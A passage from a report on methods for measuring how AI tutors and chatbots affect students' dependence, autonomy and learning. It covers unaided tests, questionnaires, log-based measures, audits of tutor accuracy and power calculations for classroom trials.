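*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (Fan and Liu, 2026) surveyed university students in the humanities and social sciences, whose most pressing concerns were limited accuracy and overreliance. Students can evidently doubt a chatbot's answers and still feel dependent on them. The experiment with statistics learners showed that doubting the answers in general is much easier than catching a particular mistake.

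These surveys measure concern rather than dependence. A student may believe that AI damages critical thinking but consider herself an exception, and a teacher asked about "students" has to generalise from the ones she remembers. A school cannot tell from either answer whether a particular pupil could have done a piece of homework alone.

When researchers have compared students' own judgements with tests or logs, the match has varied:

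| Setting | What students reported | What tests or logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish school, open chatbot | They had learned as much as classmates | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Middlebury College | AI had raised their later scores by 3.0 points | An estimated gain of 3.9 points |
| Chess clubs | The button was hurting their learning | Less than half the improvement |
| ALEKS and wider student surveys | Little change in how they studied | Study time down by 26.9% among college students |

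Students miss the harm partly because effort can feel like failure. Strömberg and colleagues cite research in which students took the strain of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. Students who judge their learning this way will think their homework is going well when AI has made it easy. Michigan's course evaluations fit this explanation only loosely. Students' ratings of their own understanding didn't change after ChatGPT's release, but their grades didn't clearly change either.

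Students seem able to report how much they use AI. In China, the exam scores of students who reported more hours of use each week also fell more, which would be unlikely if their answers were mostly noise. All of them may have understated their hours, but as long as the heaviest users still gave the highest figures, researchers could use the survey to identify who was most at risk. Understatement would be a bigger problem in a survey that tracked changes in use over the years, because students might become more or less willing to admit to using AI.

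Nor does worry reliably change what students do. In the RAND surveys, as among the chess players, it went along with heavier use.

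## Measuring autonomy, accuracy and dependence in a classroom

Suppose a school gives an AI maths tutor to some of its classes for six weeks and wants to know how it affects the pupils. The school can learn a good deal from ordinary tests, a short questionnaire, the tutor's logs and a few hours of a maths teacher's time. All of these measures can mislead, mostly in predictable ways.

### Two unaided tests

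The best way to measure dependence is to test pupils without AI and compare those who practised with the tutor to similar pupils who practised without it. The school should give two such tests. The first comes straight after practice and covers the same skill with new numbers, such as 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. The second comes three or four weeks later and uses new material, such as a word problem that requires pupils to set up a bracket themselves. Adak and colleagues warn against treating immediate tests, delayed tests and tests of transfer as interchangeable, because they support different claims.

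The first test is also practice, so it may raise scores on the second. The comparison stays fair because both groups take it, but the second test then measures how much pupils remember after a lesson and a test, rather than after a lesson alone. A school can avoid this by giving the first test to only a random half of each group.

A school could cheaply copy the design of the NUMI trial in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned each pupil to practise one of two topics, then tested everyone on both a week later. A pupil's score on the topic she had not practised showed roughly how she would have done without the lesson. Pupils who had neither the AI tutor nor the mastery rule averaged only 0.108 more correct answers, out of two, on the topic they had practised than on the other. Two questions per topic are too few to measure such a small benefit for one class, so a school should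 use eight or ten. It should also have teachers read from a common script and not answer questions about the maths, as they did in the trial.

### The gap between aided and unaided scores

A school can also compare how far scores drop when the tutor goes away:

excess gap = (practice score − unaided score, with the tutor) − (practice score − unaided score, without it)

Subtracting the second bracket adjusts for a test that is harder than the practice. But a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the tutor did harm. In the earlier illustration of the Turkish trial, the control group scored 30 in both practice and the exam, the open chatbot group scored 44 and 25, and the guided tutor group scored 68 and 30. The excess gap is 19 points for the open chatbot and 38 for the guided tutor, so the guided tutor looks twice as bad, even though its students did better in the exam. The gap measures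 how far practice scores overstate what students can do alone. To find out whether the tutor harmed them, the school has to compare the groups' unaided scores.

### Time before giving up

Over-dependence can also make a student less willing to work alone. Liu and colleagues measured this by counting skipped problems. In their second experiment, they also gave the control group a sidebar, which contained solutions the participants had already seen. They removed it when the AI group lost its assistant, so both groups saw something disappear from the screen before the final problems.

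Counting skips shows whether a pupil gave up but not how long she tried. Most exercise software can record the time between opening a problem and skipping it. But a pupil who solves a problem in 40 seconds never gives up, so her time doesn't show how long she would have persisted. To get round this, the school can include one or two unmarked problems that almost nobody in the class can solve, then compare how many pupils are still working after one, two and three minutes. It should tell pupils beforehand that some problems may be too hard for them, and go through the solutions afterwards.

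The time recorded on a problem includes time when the pupil isn't working, and giving up quickly on a problem they can't solve may be good judgement. Persistence is therefore best used alongside the test scores.

### Why homework marks no longer serve

A homework mark used to be a rough measure of what a pupil could do by herself. Now it also reflects any tool she used, so a higher mark may mean that she learned more or copied more. Pupils in the comparison classes can also use a chatbot at home, so comparing homework marks between the two groups is nearly meaningless. In the Chinese records described earlier, higher homework marks among AI users went with lower exam scores.

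*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from four university courses. Where AI was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

Homework is still useful as practice. A teacher who wants to know what pupils learned from it can change the numbers in one of the problems and have the class solve it on paper at the start of the next lesson. If a pupil gets full marks at home and none in class several weeks running, she probably needs help, whatever the reason.

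### Questionnaires on autonomy

A questionnaire is the natural way to find out whether students feel in charge of their learning. In the Learning Climate Questionnaire, an established example from self-determination theory, students rate how far they agree that their teacher offers them choices, understands their point of view and encourages questions. A school can replace "my teacher" with "the tutor", but evidence that the original works doesn't automatically apply to the new version. Students may also find it odd to rate whether software understands them.

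A student may score high on feeling free because an open chatbot does whatever she asks, even while she learns to do less. The school therefore also needs to measure self-regulated learning, the capacity side of autonomy. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 questions from an existing questionnaire on online learning, which cover confidence, two kinds of motivation, and how students plan and monitor their work. The answers were consistent with one another but had no significant link with how the same students used a chatbot. Students may not know how they study, or their habits may depend more on the task than on their general attitudes.

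Other questionnaires ask about reliance on AI directly. Hou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, developed one for university students, who fill it in after a task. It measures four kinds of use:

- reflective use, such as revising prompts and using AI to improve one's own draft
- cautious use, such as looking for errors and sometimes discarding a reply
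- thoughtless use, such as pasting in the task and handing in the reply almost unchanged
- collaborative use, such as discussing a reply with classmates

Hou and colleagues found this structure in 800 responses about designing a 3D maze game, then checked it on 730 more about the maze and 1,173 about drafting a policy. They also compared high scorers' answers with their chat histories.

Students scored higher on reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use in the maze task than in the policy task. A class can therefore become both more reflective and more thoughtless, which a single combined reliance score would hide. Because scores vary by task, a school should compare classes only on the same task. The questionnaire may not capture cautious use well, and the researchers have not yet tested it on school pupils or on a wider range of students than their mostly high-performing sample.

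### Help requests after an attempt

Logs show what students did, which makes them a useful check on questionnaires. A simple measure of autonomy is:

share of help requests after an attempt = requests made after the student's own attempt at that problem ÷ all help requests

If a pupil asks for help 20 times and had already entered an answer or a line of working 13 of those times, her share of requests made after an attempt is 65%. A rise in this share over the term would suggest that she is using the tutor more like Zimmerman's self-regulated learner.

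Three things can make this measure inaccurate. The log doesn't include attempts on paper. A pupil can type "x = 1" just to have something on record. And if the tutor refuses to help before an attempt, every pupil scores 100%. The school would then have to lift the rule for a few lessons to see whether pupils still try a problem before asking for help.

The share also leaves out pupils who never ask. In the Khanmigo trial, the main problem was that pupils made mistakes and didn't ask for help. The school should therefore also measure how often pupils ask for help after two wrong attempts in a row. It shouldn't aim for 100%, because some pupils will find the mistake themselves on the third attempt.

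The school should also use logs from the whole term. For one optional tool that Kobler and colleagues studied, 59% of a semester's interactions took place in a single exam week, and a sample from that week would be a poor guide to how students normally studied.

### Coding conversations with RelianceScope

The share of requests after an attempt doesn't show what a student asked for or what she did with the reply. RelianceScope, which Jin and colleagues published in February 2026, codes both. For the bracket problem, the codes might look like this:

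| Mode | Asking for help | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the equation | Copies x = 17 |
| Active | Asks why 3x − 4 is wrong | Corrects the line the tutor pointed out |
| Constructive | Asks for a similar example, not the answer | Works out her own solution from the tutor's outline |

Combining the three ways of asking with the three ways of using a reply gives nine patterns. The coder divides each conversation into segments that each deal with one piece of knowledge, such as expanding a bracket, and assigns each segment one pattern. The coder also notes whether a pretest showed that the student already knew the material, and whether the material was central to the lesson. In a statistics lesson, for example, copying a line of routine code matters less than copying the statistical reasoning.

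Jin and colleagues tried the method on 79 university students who were building a to-do app with a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. In the most common pattern, which made up 44% of the 427 segments, the student was passive both in asking and in using the reply. But in 46% of segments, the student asked in one mode and used the reply in another. One student kept pasting in the instructions but then used the replies to write the code independently. Classifying only the requests would have labeled that student as heavily dependent.

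Students relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not they already knew the material. This is worrying because a student who regulated her learning well would give the chatbot the work she already knew how to do and practise the rest herself. Counting messages could not have revealed this pattern.

There is less evidence that the patterns predict learning. Students who more often asked a specific question and then copied the reply did worse on the final test, and those who pasted in the task but built their own solution did better. The other seven patterns had no clear relationship with scores. The average final score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to differ, and Jin and colleagues don't claim to have established a link between the patterns and learning.

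The coding rules also tend to understate dependence, because when a segment contains both passive and constructive behaviour, the coder records only the constructive part. Jin and colleagues dropped 11 more logs because the students had pasted in code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. In a school, students who do this could be the ones who depend on AI most.

Coding takes time, and after four rounds of practice the human coders agreed on 83.6% of codes for how students asked but only 71.6% for how they used the reply. The best language models matched the human codes 72.0% and 63.3% of the time, respectively, and were better at spotting passive behaviour than at separating active from constructive behaviour. A school could let a model pick out passive segments and have a teacher check a sample. To code how students use replies, the software must record their work as well as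 the chat, which is easier when students are programming than when they are doing algebra on paper.

### Students who click through hints

Long before chatbots, researchers were measuring how students misused help in hand-built tutoring software. Some students clicked through the hints too fast to read them, stopping only at the answer. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a 2006 study of a geometry tutor in which students misused hints in 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid clicks counted as one action. A school can therefore compare two products' misuse rates fairly only if both count actions in the same way.

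Clicking through hints is a form of "gaming the system", which means exploiting how the software works to finish without learning. To detect it, researchers first label short stretches of log by hand. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cut the logs of a chemistry tutor into clips of eight actions and looked for patterns such as rapid guessing. They found gaming in 39 of 117 clips. Others have trained software on labels like these to find gaming in much larger logs.

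Such detectors don't always work on new material. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues built one that worked well with new groups of students but less well with new lessons, where the same behaviour could look different in the log. A later version by Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) worked with both, and separated two types of gaming that had different consequences for learning.

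A detector can also mistake sensible behaviour for abuse. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) pointed out that many detectors penalise a student for going straight to the last hint, though she may want to study it as a worked example. The ten students in the chemistry study, who talked aloud as they worked, were still engaged when they gamed. They often said more than at other times and noticed more of their errors, but they planned less. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which features of the software, such as abstract hints, explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as students' traits did. If half a class is clicking through the hints, the school should first check whether the hints are at fault.

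With a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is refusing a hint and demanding the answer. Kobler and colleagues have a language model find each hint or guiding question and classify the student's response, then calculate:

scaffolding resistance = (demands for the answer + 0.5 × hints ignored) ÷ all hints

If a tutor gives ten hints, and the student works with four, ignores three and demands the answer after the other three, her resistance score is (3 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45. The researchers chose the 0.5 weight by judgement, so a score of 0.45 has no fixed meaning, but a school can use the score to see whether resistance rises or falls. A rise might indicate dependence or bad hints. GPT-5 gave the same rating as a person in 63% of conversations when it judged each exchange separately, and in 47% when it read the whole conversation. Two people gave the same rating in 60%.

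### Auditing the tutor's replies

To measure accuracy, a maths teacher should read a random sample of the tutor's replies together with the student's working. Without the working, she can catch false statements but can't tell whether the tutor misjudged the student's work. She should record four faults separately: false statements, wrong judgements of the student's work, agreement with a student who is wrong, and unjustified certainty.

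The sample must include replies that nobody complained about. If the teacher checks 300 replies, each from a different conversation, and finds 15 with an error, the sample's error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If she finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%. Three hundred replies from only ten conversations would give a much less reliable estimate, because one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a conversation.

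A simple random sample of the tutor's replies may contain few of the hardest cases. Suppose 80% of replies are to correct work and 20% are to mistakes. The teacher can read 150 of each, then weight the results by those shares. If 2% of the replies to correct work and 12% of the replies to mistakes contain an error, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The school should also report the 12%, because that is the rate for the students who need the tutor most.

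A second teacher should check at least part of the sample without seeing the first teacher's verdicts. If possible, the school should mix in some replies written by human tutors, since the AI tutor's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human tutors make mistakes.

### Whether students accept the right advice

How much an error matters depends on what students do with it. The school needs two rates:

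- correct advice accepted = times a student adopts correct advice ÷ times she receives it
- wrong advice rejected = times a student declines wrong advice ÷ times she receives it

Neither the rate of accepting correct advice nor the rate of rejecting wrong advice is useful alone, since a student who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and one who rejects everything scores 100% on the second. Suppose one class accepts 90% of correct advice and rejects 20% of wrong advice, while another accepts 60% and rejects 50%. Both classes accept correct advice 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice (90% against 80% in the first class, 60% against 50% in the second). The second class looks more critical because it is more suspicious of all advice, but it is no better at telling good advice from bad.

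To measure the rates properly, the software should ask for the student's own answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Only cases in which the advice differs from the first answer should count, because when the two match, the student may have already known the answer. This works for algebra but not for an essay, where a student may take half of a suggestion and rewrite the rest. Hou and colleagues developed their questionnaire partly because counts of accepted and rejected advice miss much of how people work on open-ended problems.

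### Planting errors responsibly

A good tutor may make too few mistakes for a school to measure the second rate, so a researcher may want to plant some. Planting mistakes means deliberately teaching students something false, and earlier experiments found that such errors can badly reduce learners' accuracy during practice.

An ethics committee should approve the plan first. Parents should give consent, and pupils should agree for themselves, knowing that they can refuse without affecting their marks. Both should know that some replies will contain mistakes, though not which ones. Because the participants are children, this warning is justified even though it will bias the results. It will make pupils more alert than usual, so the study will probably overestimate how often they catch errors in ordinary use.

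The researcher should not plant errors about safety or about anything in a coming exam, and should correct every planted error before the lesson ends. Each pupil should see every error she received beside the correction, hear why the researcher used it, and solve a similar problem correctly. A general announcement that "some answers were wrong" is not enough, because pupils who missed an error won't know which belief to drop. Anyone who leaves early needs the same debriefing the next day. A short quiz a week later can show whether any pupils still believe an error, so the teacher can reteach the point to them.

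A gentler method is for the teacher to hand out printed conversations between a tutor and an imaginary student, say that some contain mistakes, and ask the class to find them. This deceives nobody and is a useful lesson, but it measures whether pupils can find errors when asked to, not whether they look for errors unprompted. Either exercise should come after the last unaided test, so that it can't affect the scores.

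### OpenAI's measurement suite

AI companies have begun to develop their own measures. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) describes a "Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite" that the company is developing with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite finds moments in ChatGPT conversations when someone is learning, grades how well each one went, and tracks each learner's persistence, planning and engagement over time. ChatGPT also gives students standard tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and schools can add exam results. One measure, "autonomous motivation", is about whether learners direct their own studies or let the model do so.

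The partners are testing the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, and OpenAI plans to release it publicly once they have validated it. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that the two universities were still working on new measures with OpenAI when its research network first met.

OpenAI built the suite because of a randomised study of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in a microeconomics exam, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The company concluded that one-off test scores miss too much. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* openly expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works.

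OpenAI is right that a single test misses a lot, and following the same students for months would fill a gap in the research. But a company that grades conversations with its own product can easily measure how good the conversations are instead of how much students learn. The suite also doesn't capture what students do with other chatbots. A school that takes part should insist on delayed tests without AI, set and marked by its own teachers, and use the conversation grades to explain those results.

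### A trial with 24 classes

Now suppose the school joins with others to run a proper trial. They have 600 students in 24 classes of 25, and give the tutor to 12 classes chosen at random. Everyone takes a pretest in week 1, the tutor runs from week 2 to week 7, and students take the unaided tests in weeks 7 and 11. The schools should name one main outcome in advance, such as the week-11 score. If they tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, a tutor with no effect would have a 40% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them.

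Students in the same class share a teacher and often a similar level, so their scores resemble one another, and 25 classmates provide less information than 25 unconnected students. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this. An ICC of 0.15 means that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes. The design effect shows how much information the trial loses as a result:

design effect = 1 + (class size − 1) × ICC = 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6

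effective number of students = 600 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 130

The 600 students count as only about 130. The schools can then work out the smallest effect that the trial has a good chance of detecting:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(4 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.49 SD

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is this large. The 4 appears because the trial compares two halves of the sample. A slightly stricter calculation that accounts for the small number of classes gives 0.51 SD. On a test with an SD of 12 points, 0.49 SD is about six points.

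If the schools randomised students singly, the design effect would disappear:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.23 SD

Comparing students only with their own classmates would improve this a little, to about 0.21 SD.

Randomising individual students can lead to spillover, because students with the tutor sit next to students without it and may share its hints or their login. In Gallegos's trial in Chile, about 35% of the students who were not supposed to get the advice saw it anyway. If the tutor's true effect is 0.30 SD but the comparison students get a third of the benefit, the trial will measure about 0.20 SD on average, and its chance of a significant result will fall from about 96% to about 69%.

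Even so, randomising individual students would be more likely to detect an effect unless the comparison students got more than about half the benefit (1 − 0.23 ÷ 0.49 = 0.53). But its estimate would be too small, and the schools might reject a useful tutor or miss a harmful one. NUMI limited sharing between students by running for a single lesson. Friends have far more time to share over six weeks, so randomising whole classes is probably better. If a teacher has two classes, the schools should randomly choose one to get the tutor, so that differences between teachers don't distort the result.

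A pretest recovers much of the lost precision. Some students would do well in week 11 with or without a tutor, and an earlier test predicts who they are. If pretest and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the pretest explains about half the variation (0.7² = 0.49), both between classes and within them. The remaining half gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.49 × √0.5, or about 0.35 SD:

| Who is randomised | Without a pretest | With a pretest |
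|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | 0.49 SD | 0.35 SD |
| Single students | 0.23 SD | 0.16 SD |

Without a pretest, the schools would need 48 classes to reach 0.35 SD. Adding students to the existing classes would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between classes. Increasing class size to 50 would only lower the figure from 0.49 SD to 0.47 SD.

For the same reason, losing a few students from each class barely reduces precision. If five in every class miss the final test, the smallest detectable effect rises only to 0.50 SD. Bias is the greater danger, because if the weakest students in the tutor classes stay away after losing confidence, the tutor will look better than it is. The schools can also use the pretest to check whether the missing students in the two groups started at similar levels.

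Most of the gains in the classroom trials described earlier were 0.15 SD or smaller, and 24 classes are too few to detect them, even with a pretest. Detecting a gain of 0.15 SD by randomising whole classes would take about 128 classes, or 3,200 students. A smaller trial can still reveal serious harm or an unusually good tutor. But even if 24 classes show no difference at all, the result is compatible with a loss of 0.2 SD, so the schools can't tell parents that the tutor is harmless.
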